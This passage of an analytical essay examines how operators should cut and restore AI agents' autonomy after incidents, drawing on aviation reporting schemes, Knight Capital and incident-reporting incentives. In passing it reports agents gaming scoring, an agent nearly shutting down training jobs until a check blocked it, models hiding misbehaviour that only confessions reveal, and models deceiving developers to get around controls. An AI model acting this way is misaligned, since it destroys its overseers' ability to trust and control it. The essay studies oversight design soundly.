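A company's account of what it has fixed shouldn't be enough to end a restriction. A period without incidents at a lower level of autonomy, like the Cloud Security Alliance's eight weeks, would provide better evidence. For Waymo, that could mean eight weeks of freeway driving with specialists behind the wheel, provided that the cars met enough closed lanes to test the repair. Keeping the cars off freeways for a set time wouldn't test it, because a car that isn't allowed on freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Under the count rule, its record would be clean after 30 days even if nobody had changed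 the software.

### Thresholds that start a review

An operator can use a number to decide when someone must investigate and leave the restriction to that person. Aviation has long worked this way. A twin-engine aircraft that loses an engine has to reach an airport on the other one, so regulators limit how far from an airport it may fly, measured in minutes of flying on a single engine. Section 121.374 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations sets a rate of engine shutdowns for each range. Outside the North Pacific, which has slightly different limits, these are:

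| Permitted distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.02 |

The airline calculates its rate over the past 12 months. If the rate is above the threshold, the airline must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors, and within 30 days report its findings and any corrective action to the regulator. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself reduce how far the aircraft may fly.

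This is sensible because engine shutdowns are rare. For an airline whose engines run for fewer than 20,000 hours a year in total, a single shutdown exceeds even the loosest threshold, and one shutdown may be bad luck. Reviewers can find out whether a bird hit the engine or a mechanic has been fitting a part incorrectly across the fleet. The thresholds also become stricter as the aircraft gets more freedom. The retailer could copy this by investigating sooner when the agent's daily limit is $5,000 than when it is $500.

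However, a refund agent with its full limit could lose $150,000 in the 30 days before the report is due if a fraudster knows the right message. The retailer therefore needs to decide what the agent may do during the review. It could automatically cut the limit to $1,000 a day when wrong refunds reach a threshold, and give a named employee two working days to find the cause. If the courier's feed caused the errors, the employee can restore the full limit the same afternoon. If the employee finds a trick that works on every claim, they can stop the agent completely.

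The retailer also has to choose what happens if the employee doesn't decide in time. Under pure discretion, an agent keeps its autonomy until someone acts, even if the manager is just too busy or timid to restrict it. The lower limit should instead stay in place until someone gives a written reason to raise it. This keeps some of the commitment that the incentive argument requires, because the developer can count on a cut after heavy losses and has to produce evidence to reverse it. This rule won't help much if the employee approves every request, so the decision should go to someone whose department doesn't benefit from fast refunds.

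California has part of such a system. A police officer who thinks a robotaxi's driving created a clear danger of injury can mark the notice for priority review, and the company must then send it to the DMV within 24 hours instead of 72. But according to the California State Assembly paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with the notice. The paper also notes that officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the review starts only if the company forwards the notice.

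## The case for limits set before any harm: losses too large to learn from

A contraction rule and an investigation both start after something has gone wrong. If the refund agent sends the whole customer database to a stranger, the retailer can cut the agent's autonomy to zero within a minute, but the stranger will still have the database. People who favour limits set in advance want permissions to depend on the worst harm an action could cause, however little harm the agent has caused so far.

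### When a loss exceeds the assumed bound

The guarantee from finance fails if the investor has underestimated the worst possible loss. With a peak of 100, a floor of 80 and an assumed worst loss of half the exposure, Hsieh's condition permits an exposure of 40. If the investment becomes worthless overnight, the account falls from 100 to 60, below the floor, and the rule reduces the exposure to zero only after the loss. An investor who had known that the whole investment could be lost would have held no more than 20.

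Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, measured this danger for funds that promise to pay back a fixed amount (the floor) and keep their exposure at a multiple m of the cushion above it. If prices move smoothly and the fund trades continuously, the floor is safe for any m, so a fund could raise its expected return indefinitely, at no risk, by choosing a larger m. Fund managers know this doesn't hold in practice, because a sudden fall can take the fund through its floor before they can sell. They call this danger "gap risk".

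Because exposure is m times the cushion, a single price fall of 1/m uses up the whole cushion. With m at 2, that is a fall of a half, and with m at 5, a fall of a fifth. If falls at least that large come at random, λ times a year on average, the chance that the fund breaks its floor within T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

This formula doesn't include the size of the cushion. After a loss, the fund cuts its exposure in proportion to the smaller cushion, so a fall of 1/m would still break the floor. The cut only reduces how far below the floor the fund lands.

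Cont and Tankov fitted their model to ten years of daily share prices. A fund would have had a 5% chance of breaking its floor within five years at a multiple of about 5.5 with Microsoft shares, or 6 with General Motors. The two funds had similar risks of breaking the floor, but the Microsoft fund stood to lose far more if it did. Microsoft shares had an expected return of about 30% a year, so the fund would probably have built up a large cushion, and therefore a large exposure, before the crash. Similarly, an agent whose operator keeps rewarding a clean record with more permissions has the most autonomy just before its first catastrophe.

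These estimates are only as reliable as the data on large falls. At a multiple of 2, the formula gives the Microsoft fund a five-year risk of less than one in a billion, but that figure is extrapolated from much smaller falls. Similarly, a log of $400 mistakes contains almost no information about how often an agent will leak a database.

Assuming that ordinary errors are more variable doesn't solve the problem. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) compared a smooth price model with one that had occasional jumps, including a sudden fall about once every ten years. The smooth model matched the other's gap risk only when its volatility was raised from 20% to about 62%. The paper rejects this adjustment as a way to price or hedge the risk.

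### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Losses can also arrive faster than a rule can respond. On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated order router cost Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Orders meant for the new code activated a disused function on that server. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the part that kept count and never retested the rest. The router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

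That is a loss of roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. A rule that updates its limit once a day, like the retailer's, would have responded after it was over. Knight already had several limits, which failed for different reasons:

- The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount.
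- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades. It sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy.
- A cap on order prices didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

Knight did have an automatic shutdown triggered by losses, but only for certain strategies in one trading group.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction in the same way. So Knight is evidence against relying on human judgement as well as on slow formulas. A loss rule that ran every second and could block orders would have saved most of the money.

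A firm-wide limit on positions, checked before each order, would have been better still because it could have acted before losses appeared. Checking each order separately would have achieved little, since most of them would have looked like ordinary share trades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, and a rule for restoring autonomy is of little use to a firm that may not survive its first large incident.

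### Learning when some errors are permanent

Garcelon and colleagues had to assume that no mistake is permanent, and most learning theory does the same. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens when mistakes can be permanent with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

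Some theorists avoid the difficulty by judging a learner only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, a learner in Hell counts as performing perfectly, because no other action would be any better.

A more useful solution is to ask someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can act on each input or ask a mentor what to do. Let μ be the chance that a given step avoids catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the chance of getting through all T steps:

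μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The chance of avoiding catastrophe on every claim is the product of the chances for each claim, and small risks lower that product much more than they lower the average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each claim has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 claims without one. The agent never observes μ, the chance of avoiding catastrophe on a given claim, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers instead of from its losses.

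Their first result is that, in some settings, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into so many small regions, each with its own right answer, that the agent has to guess in most of them.

The positive result needs stronger assumptions. The mentor must almost always be safe, because the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. The mentor's answer for one input must also be nearly as safe for a similar input, with the added risk at most proportional to the difference between the inputs. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn in settings where no mistake is permanent.

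The algorithm then works as follows:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier input on which the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that input is too different, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep learning.

As T grows, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of inputs on which it asks for help both shrink to zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also do their job well and whose actions change the situations they face next. A refund agent of this kind would ask the mentor about its first gift-card claim even if it had never made a mistake, and would gain autonomy as the mentor answered more questions.

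The agent may have to ask for help very often to get this guarantee. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million claims is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. An agent might need fewer in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

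Similarity is also hard to define for computer commands. One misplaced space can turn a command that deletes a folder into one that deletes most of a disk, so the operator would have to compare the effects of commands instead of their text.

### Grading actions by their possible consequences

Several designs grade each action before it runs. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes this as a shift from trusting the agent to trusting the individual action. Its system can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action by whether it can be undone, whether it affects anything beyond the user's own files and whether it gives someone lasting access. *Think Before You Act* (2026) requires human confirmation for irreversible actions, even those that appear to comply with every rule.

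He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, give a detailed version for agents that manage computing infrastructure. The agent can't change anything directly. It submits a proposal, which software turns into a contract listing the target, the conditions and the way to reverse the change. The system then calculates a consequence score:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the number of things the action could affect, P the extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard it would be to reverse and U the uncertainty about all this. The Greek letters are weights, which engineers set by replaying past incidents and comparing the grades with expert opinion. The score, together with the institution's policy and local law, determines the level:

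| Level | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diagnostic query | Agent may only read |
| 1 | Batch restarts | Agent drafts, a person submits |
| 2 | Restarting a service that stores no data | Automatic policy check |
| 3 | Adding capacity or undoing a release | Approval by several automated reviewers |
| 4 | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | Automated reviewers and human signatures |
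| 5 | Deleting audit logs | Agent may never do it |

A weighted sum can understate an action that is terrible in only one respect, such as permanently deleting a small but vital file, so the institution's power to raise the level or ban an action outright is essential. The score doesn't include the agent's record, but He and Yu add a contraction rule that lets a controller lower the maximum level after anomalies. They tested the system with 2,500 simulated requests on one workstation, which shows that the checks can run but not how much harm they would prevent.

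Grading has to account for an action's details. Changing the number of running copies of a service is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore bars agents from setting it to zero, and enforces the ban in the server that carries out the command, so that it still applies if an attacker takes over the agent. A budget based on past behaviour gives little protection against that attack, because the attacker gets whatever autonomy the agent had earned.

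These designs are hard to apply to an agent that can run any command. Such an agent could in principle do almost anything, so a strict worst-case rule would leave it with no permissions. Before applying such a rule, the operator has to divide the agent's work into narrow actions with limited effects.

Steps that look harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In He and Yu's example, an agent opens a firewall, widens an access role, undoes a release and exports logs. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* gives its highest grade only to sequences of increasing severity, such as copying data out and then deleting it.

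*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users who get too many approval requests start granting them by reflex. It recommends blocking the most dangerous actions outright and approving low-risk ones automatically, so that people review only the rest.

### Near misses as warnings

Supporters of a contraction rule can reply that catastrophes usually follow near misses. If so, a rule that counts near misses could reduce autonomy in time.

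Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the disused function before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data for live quotes. The SEC criticised Knight for changing only what would prevent that exact problem from recurring.

A contraction rule might not have done better. If it treated each kind of failure separately, as Malik's does, it would have restricted the trading desk but not the order router. With a 30-day window, the loss would have stopped counting about nine months before the disaster.

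The idea that small incidents predict large ones comes from industrial safety. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich reported 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury, a pattern known as the safety triangle. Researchers can't check the ratio because his original data are unavailable.

Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, used records from 27,466 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether near misses and injuries predict fatal accidents. Each near miss in one year raised a mine's likelihood of a fatal accident the next year by 8%. Larger mines have more near misses and more fatal accidents, and the increase fell to 2% after accounting for hours worked. At that rate, about 35 extra near misses would double the likelihood. Each permanently disabling injury raised the likelihood by 37% after the same adjustment.

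This evidence supports the reply, but it concerns ordinary fatal accidents more than disasters. Moore and colleagues counted each fatal accident once, so the explosion that killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine counted the same as an accident that killed one person. The near misses were also serious, because mines have to report only events such as roof falls, fires and explosions. Even so, their causes differed from those of the deaths. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses but 9% of deaths, while haulage vehicles and equipment caused 29% of deaths and less than 1% of near misses.

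Other studies disagree about whether small and large accidents share causes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, cite research on both sides. Nash (2008), in *Preventing death on the job*, reported that many companies had reduced their total injury rates while deaths continued as before. In ISHN's *A new view of the great safety pyramid* (2014), Dave Rebbitt concluded that managing minor incidents prevents only minor incidents.

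These objections weaken the case for safety campaigns more than the case for a contraction rule. Fixing the causes of small accidents prevents large ones only if they have the same causes. An operator using a contraction rule needs only a sign that risk has gone up, as long as the rule then removes the dangerous permission. For example, cutting the refund agent's spending limit after 20 blocked attempts to email customer data wouldn't stop the next email.

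The operator should count near misses by the harm they could have caused, with a separate count for each kind of harm. The Anthropic agent that nearly shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips should lose the power to stop jobs after one such event, even though nothing was lost. But that event was a near miss only because an automated check stopped the commands. Without a limit already in place, the operator might have had no warning before a catastrophe.

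### Which harms suit each approach

The retailer can estimate how much the agent could lose before its limits are next updated, including undiscovered losses. If that amount fits within the loss allowance, a contraction rule is suitable. Wrong refunds meet this test if the daily limit is low enough and audits are quick. They are common enough to measure, and the retailer can absorb the cost. When many small payments could add up quickly, the retailer also needs a cap on total payments, which the system checks before each one.

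A leak of the customer database fails the test however well the refund agent has performed in the past. A conformal controller would also be unsuitable, because it limits only the average loss. The retailer should give the agent no way to export the database.

Operators can sometimes make a permanent action reversible. Deleting an order record is permanent if there is no backup, but if the retailer keeps deleted records for 30 days, an employee can undo a mistake in a few minutes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly recommends pairing every tool that changes a system directly with one that only proposes the change for a person to review. It still includes budgets and automatic cutoffs for agents that keep repeating a failed repair, and describes this repetition as the most likely harm in practice because it doesn't require an attacker.

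## The case for protecting reports: whether automatic penalties hide incidents

A rule can count near misses only if the operator learns about them. Anthropic's automated check recorded the commands it stopped, but sometimes the only witness to a mistake is a person who would rather not report it. Aviation safety specialists have argued for decades that organisations learn from such people, and that they stop reporting mistakes when doing so harms them. A contraction rule attaches a penalty to every report. If people respond by keeping quiet, recorded losses fall and the formula gives the agent more autonomy, even though the operator knows less about what the agent is doing.

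Suppose an engineer at the start-up that runs the refund agent notices a wrong refund of $400. Under the retailer's formula, reporting it will cut the agent's daily limit by $1,000, which could reduce the start-up's income because it earns a fee on each refund. The retailer's employees also have a reason to say nothing, because they handle claims above the limit. Reporting a mistake therefore gives them more work, even though nobody meant to punish them.

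A restoration rule can add to the penalty for reporting an incident. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's eight-week rule, reporting a critical incident in the seventh week wastes seven weeks of waiting, while reporting it in the first week wastes almost none.

### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early towards Dulles airport and hit a mountaintop in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

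The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, wanted a national reporting scheme but realised that pilots wouldn't report to the body that could suspend their licences. It asked NASA, which can't punish them, to collect the reports instead. NASA's staff remove anything that could identify the reporter and later destroy the original report. The scheme has received more than 2.3 million reports since April 1976, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

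Pilots who report also gain some protection from penalties. Under the FAA terms quoted in NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not reveal that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of any other rule in the previous five years.

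### Denmark before and after its reporting law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of the incident reports it had received. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001, the Danish parliament changed the law to require pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report incidents, in return for confidentiality and immunity from prosecution and discipline. The immunity covers reports filed within 72 hours, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Breaching confidentiality is an offence.

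GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group, cites figures from Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it.

That 65-fold rise greatly overstates how much the controllers had been hiding, because the new system made reporting compulsory and covered minor deviations and equipment failures. Reported losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, are a better comparison. They rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports from pilots rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

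Even the threefold rise doesn't isolate the effect of immunity, because the law introduced immunity, confidentiality and a duty to report together. The fall after 1997 is a cleaner test of confidentiality. Christensen mentions no new penalty at the time, so publicity alone seems to have halved the number of reports.

A Dutch case also suggests that the threat of punishment discourages reporting. In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, which found that they bore some blame but didn't punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%, Moxon reported in Flight International. The drop could partly reflect fewer real incidents, but a trial seems unlikely to have halved them.

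### Restriction without punishment

Controllers in the Danish system can still lose permissions after a report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that the employer may retrain the controller, limit the positions they work in or withdraw their certification. The employer may do this only to restore safety, never as a penalty, and only after somebody has looked at the case. Investigators may give management the controller's name if the report suggests the controller is no longer competent.

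The view from safety science is compatible with cutting an agent's autonomy, but not with doing so automatically or penalising the person who reports. Supporters of a formula can reply that software has no licence or reputation to protect, and that restricting a faulty agent is more like switching off a faulty radar than disciplining an air traffic controller. That is a good reply when the restriction harms nobody, but restricting the refund agent costs the start-up fees and gives the retailer's employees more work.

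Aviation also has a test for whether blame is appropriate, which GAIN Working Group E takes from the psychologist James Reason. The test is whether another person with the same training and motivation might have made the same error. If so, the individual is probably blameless and the task may need to change. With people this is a thought experiment, but a retailer can run it by giving the disputed claim to several other AI models. If they all approve it, replacing the agent won't help much, although the retailer may still need to lower the limit while it redesigns the process.

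### Fewer reports or fewer incidents

A drop in recorded incidents under a contraction rule can't by itself confirm that the agent has improved. The Air Charter Safety Foundation faced the same difficulty when submissions to its reporting programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that seasonal effects, better safety and less willingness to report could all have contributed.

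Increases in reporting are just as ambiguous. Belgium's air traffic controllers now file ten times as many reports per 100,000 aircraft movements as in 2010. Their employer, skeyes, says in *Safety culture* that this doesn't mean there are more events, and attributes part of the rise to a European regulation that expanded the list of what to report. American controllers also reported far more after getting a programme of their own, according to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012).

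Insurance creates a similar problem. A driver who would lose $600 in no-claims discounts has no reason to claim for a $400 dent. An employer whose workers' compensation premium rises with each claim has a reason to discourage injured employees from filing. In both cases the insurer would see fewer claims even if accidents were as common as before. Small claims would disappear first, because a driver who needs $10,000 for repairs will claim even if it means losing the discount.

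One Danish series is more informative because overall reporting stayed high. After a safety campaign in late 2002, reports of private aircraft entering runways by mistake rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell steadily to 9 in 2006. The regulator still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year on average. If pilots had lost interest in reporting, that total should have dropped too. The fall therefore probably reflects safer flying, though private pilots could have stopped reporting this one kind of mistake.

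To tell whether incidents fell or people just stopped reporting them, researchers need a second count that the reporters don't control. The Quebec study of penalty points had one because police, rather than drivers, recorded the offences. Deaths can also serve as a check because they are very hard to hide. Nash observed that many companies cut their injury rates while deaths continued as before. This could mean that employees had stopped reporting minor injuries, or that minor injuries really fell and had different causes from the deaths.

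None of the Danish, Dutch or Belgian figures comes with such a check. Together they are good evidence that reporting responds to publicity and legal risk, but an operator can't use them to estimate what share of incidents a particular penalty would hide.

### How much a report can cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when people will report their own harmful acts. In their model, an authority examines each person who hasn't reported with probability p. If it finds a harmful act, that person pays a penalty s. Someone who reports the act pays r and escapes examination. A person who cares only about the expected cost will therefore report if

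r ≤ p × s

If the authority finds an unreported incident one time in five and then imposes a 10-point penalty, the average penalty for not reporting is 2 points. The penalty for a reported incident must therefore be at most 2 points. If the examination also misses a quarter of the incidents it looks at, the maximum falls to 1.5 points.

The retailer's formula fails this test because it cuts the limit by the same amount no matter who discovers the incident. If audits find one unreported error in five, the start-up loses $1,000 of its daily limit by reporting a $400 mistake, but only $200 on average by saying nothing. The 30-day window adds to the incentive to stay silent, because an error that an audit finds on day 31 doesn't reduce the limit at all unless the retailer counts from the day of discovery.

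The most that the retailer can take away is the whole $5,000 limit. If it does that for every concealed error, these are the largest cuts it can make for a reported one, assuming that all cuts last equally long:

| Chance of finding an unreported error | Largest cut for a reported error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $250 |
| 1 in 5 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $2,500 |
| Certain | $5,000 |

The chance of discovery has to be specific to the kind of error. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people stay silent because they know their own chance of getting caught is low. The start-up may know that audits nearly always find a duplicate payment but almost never find a refund that is $15 too high. If the retailer used the average chance of one in five, it would charge too much for reporting the $15 errors.

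A near miss that only one person saw will almost certainly stay hidden unless that person reports it, so reporting it must carry no penalty. Claude Code's count of blocked actions doesn't need this protection, because the classifier records every block automatically. An operator can therefore count near misses that a machine logs toward a cut in autonomy and exempt those that people report. The FAA's waiver similarly excludes accidents, which rarely stay secret.

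### Whether free reports make people careless

Kaplow and Shavell also proved that a discount for reporting needn't weaken deterrence. In their model, a person commits the harmful act if its benefit is at least as large as the smaller of r and p × s. If the authority sets r equal to p × s, the same people commit the act as before, but now they report it, which saves the authority the cost of examining them.

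If r is zero, however, the act carries no penalty and nothing deters it. In the earlier example, the start-up had to lose at least $10,000 after each fraud for its checks to be worthwhile, and it had $35,000 of future income at stake. If the retailer would uncover 29% of the frauds the start-up concealed, it could charge $10,000 for a reported fraud and the full $35,000 for a concealed one, and the start-up would have reason both to do the checks and to report. If the retailer would uncover only 10%, the penalty for a reported fraud could be no more than $3,500, because above that the start-up would do better to conceal it. At that penalty, the start-up would save money by skipping the checks. With complete immunity, it could skip them and report every fraud without penalty.

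Aviation's immunity for reported mistakes would be hard to copy for AI developers. Pilots who can report mistakes without penalty still have a strong reason to fly carefully because their own lives are at risk, but a developer has no comparable reason to be careful if its mistakes cost only its customers money.

Safety specialists can answer that punishment does little to prevent honest errors, since the threat of it can't make people avoid a risk they haven't noticed. This applies to an engineer who misreads a log, but less to a company deciding how many people to employ to read logs, because the company can weigh the cost of staff against the penalty. Operators therefore have more reason to give immunity to individual employees than to the developer as a company.

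### When the AI model reports its own mistakes

The best source of information about an incident is sometimes the model itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a way to train a model to follow its answer with a confession, a separate account of any misbehaviour. Training normally rewards an answer for several qualities, such as correctness, style and honesty. Researchers at OpenAI explain in an informal post that a model can learn to exploit this by producing answers that merely look good to the system that grades them. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model doesn't lose reward by reporting that it cut corners.

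OpenAI found that models admitted to bad behaviour in the confession even when they hid it in the main answer. When a confession failed, it was usually because the model was confused about the instructions or about whether a mistake had happened. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* notes that a model can't admit to an error it doesn't know about. If a fraudster persuades the refund agent that a false claim is genuine, the agent has nothing to confess. Confessions are better suited to cases such as an agent skipping its check of the courier's records.

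*Infinity Machine* (2026) gives some evidence from a research system whose agents try to beat records on various technical problems. In two of four cases in which agents gamed the scoring, their own notes or final messages had mentioned the exploit before the operator noticed it in the scores. Other agents reported faults in the operator's software instead of exploiting them, including a checking program that crashed because of unfilled placeholders.

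Four cases are too few to estimate how often agents disclose such things, but they illustrate that disclosure is useless until someone reads it. This was also the problem with Knight Capital's 97 emails. Naviair set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists to handle its controllers' reports. An operator could have a second AI model read every agent's notes, which would cost far less.

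OpenAI's method separates confession from reward, much as the American scheme separates NASA from the FAA. A contraction rule could undo that separation. If the retailer cuts the agent's limit after each confession, the current model won't necessarily confess less, because it may have no information about the limit. But if the start-up tests two new versions that make the same mistakes, and keeps the one that retains more autonomy, it will pick the one that confesses less. After several rounds of this, the retailer could have an agent that has a clean record but rarely admits errors, even if nobody at the start-up wanted that. The start-up can avoid this by choosing between versions based on audited errors.

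### What AI incident laws require

Laws on AI incidents mostly concern much larger harms than wrong refunds. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones:

| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
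| California's SB 53 | Injury or death after theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. The European definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened, so it wouldn't cover a near miss like the one at Anthropic. California's includes one kind of event that may come before any harm: a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI.

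Before reporting an incident, companies need to know what a regulator or court may do with the information. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the EU's framework by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities, as aviation has done. The proposal implies that the Act doesn't yet give companies that protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise cites NASA's scheme to show how confidentiality can encourage reports. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they disclose serious risks, which is different from protecting a company that reports its own incident.

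California's DMV both receives reports from driverless car companies and restricts their fleets, an arrangement that the FAA avoided. The state's rules partly compensate by defining some reportable events in physical terms. According to the California State Assembly paper, a company testing cars must report any braking harder than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A company could still withhold the data, but it couldn't honestly claim that such an event was too minor to report.

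### Choosing a remedy

Better independent detection, through audits, logs and customers' complaints, makes every other remedy work better, because reported incidents can then carry larger penalties before hiding them becomes worthwhile. But automated monitoring has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A penalty could hide those incidents, along with any that nobody in the study found.

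A discount for self-reports is easy to add to a formula. The retailer could count a reported loss at a tenth of its value and a concealed loss in full, as long as audits would find more than a tenth of concealed losses. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often too small given the chance of detection. The discount also needs a reporting deadline, like Denmark's 72 hours, or the start-up could wait to see whether an audit was coming.

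The drawback is that a reported fault is as dangerous as a hidden one. If the start-up reports that a certain message makes the agent approve every claim, a small cut in the limit would leave the retailer exposed. The retailer has to separate restricting the agent from penalizing the start-up. It could stop the agent at once and have employees handle the claims, while paying the start-up its usual fee until a deadline for fixing the fault.

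A separate body on NASA's model protects reporters better than a company can. NASA ASRS warns that worries about liability can distort a company's own investigations, and that companies may suppress information that makes them look bad. But nobody can use an anonymous report to reduce a particular agent's autonomy. NASA passes on urgent hazards without naming the reporter, so a similar body for AI could warn every retailer about a message that fools refund agents. Anonymity would be harder to maintain in AI because there are so few large developers. For example, readers would easily recognize Waymo in a report about a very large fleet of American robotaxis.

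Voluntary reports are a poor basis for a formula that sets an agent's autonomy. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System says its reports aren't a representative sample of the underlying events, because some people report more readily than others. An operator could use voluntary reports to find and repair faults, and set the autonomy budget from audits and logs.

The last option is to penalise only concealment. Denmark fines people who fail to report, and California removed Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented its collision. This approach gives everyone a reason to report, but the operator has to show that the developer knew about the incident, so a developer could protect itself by not looking for incidents. The FAA's terms address this by starting the 10 days when the pilot knew or should have known. Similarly, the retailer could specify which checks the start-up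 must run each day and treat the start-up as knowing about anything those checks would have found. If the retailer also inspects the records of the checks, it can penalise the start-up for skipping them without penalising it for frauds it reports.

That is probably the best arrangement for the refund agent if the records are hard to fake. Otherwise, the retailer should impose some penalty for reported frauds, but keep it smaller than what the agent can expect to lose by hiding them.

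### An experiment on silence

A developer with many customers could test the objection by randomly assigning some retailers to a rule that counts self-reported errors in full and others to a rule that exempts them. In both groups, independent auditors would check a random sample of claims without knowing which errors had been reported. Their findings would estimate the true error rate, and comparing those findings with the existing reports would show what share of errors went unreported under each rule.

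The audits would have to be large. If 1% of refunds are wrong, checking 2,000 claims in each group would find about 20 errors, too few to compare reporting rates reliably. Checking 20,000 in each would find about 200, enough to distinguish a reporting rate of 60% from one of 40%, and usually enough to notice if exempting reports made errors about 30% more common. Differences between retailers would increase the number of claims to check. To save money, the auditors could plant false claims and see how many of the resulting errors staff report, but this wouldn't show whether staff had become less careful with real claims.

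If exempting reports from penalties raised the reporting rate and left the true error rate unchanged, there would be little reason to penalize them. If staff reported the same share of errors under both rules, the worry that penalties discourage reporting would be unfounded for this kind of work. A rise in both reports and errors would be the hardest result to act on, because the retailer would have to decide how many extra wrong refunds to accept in exchange for the information.

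## Whether incident counts can tell a worse agent from an unlucky one

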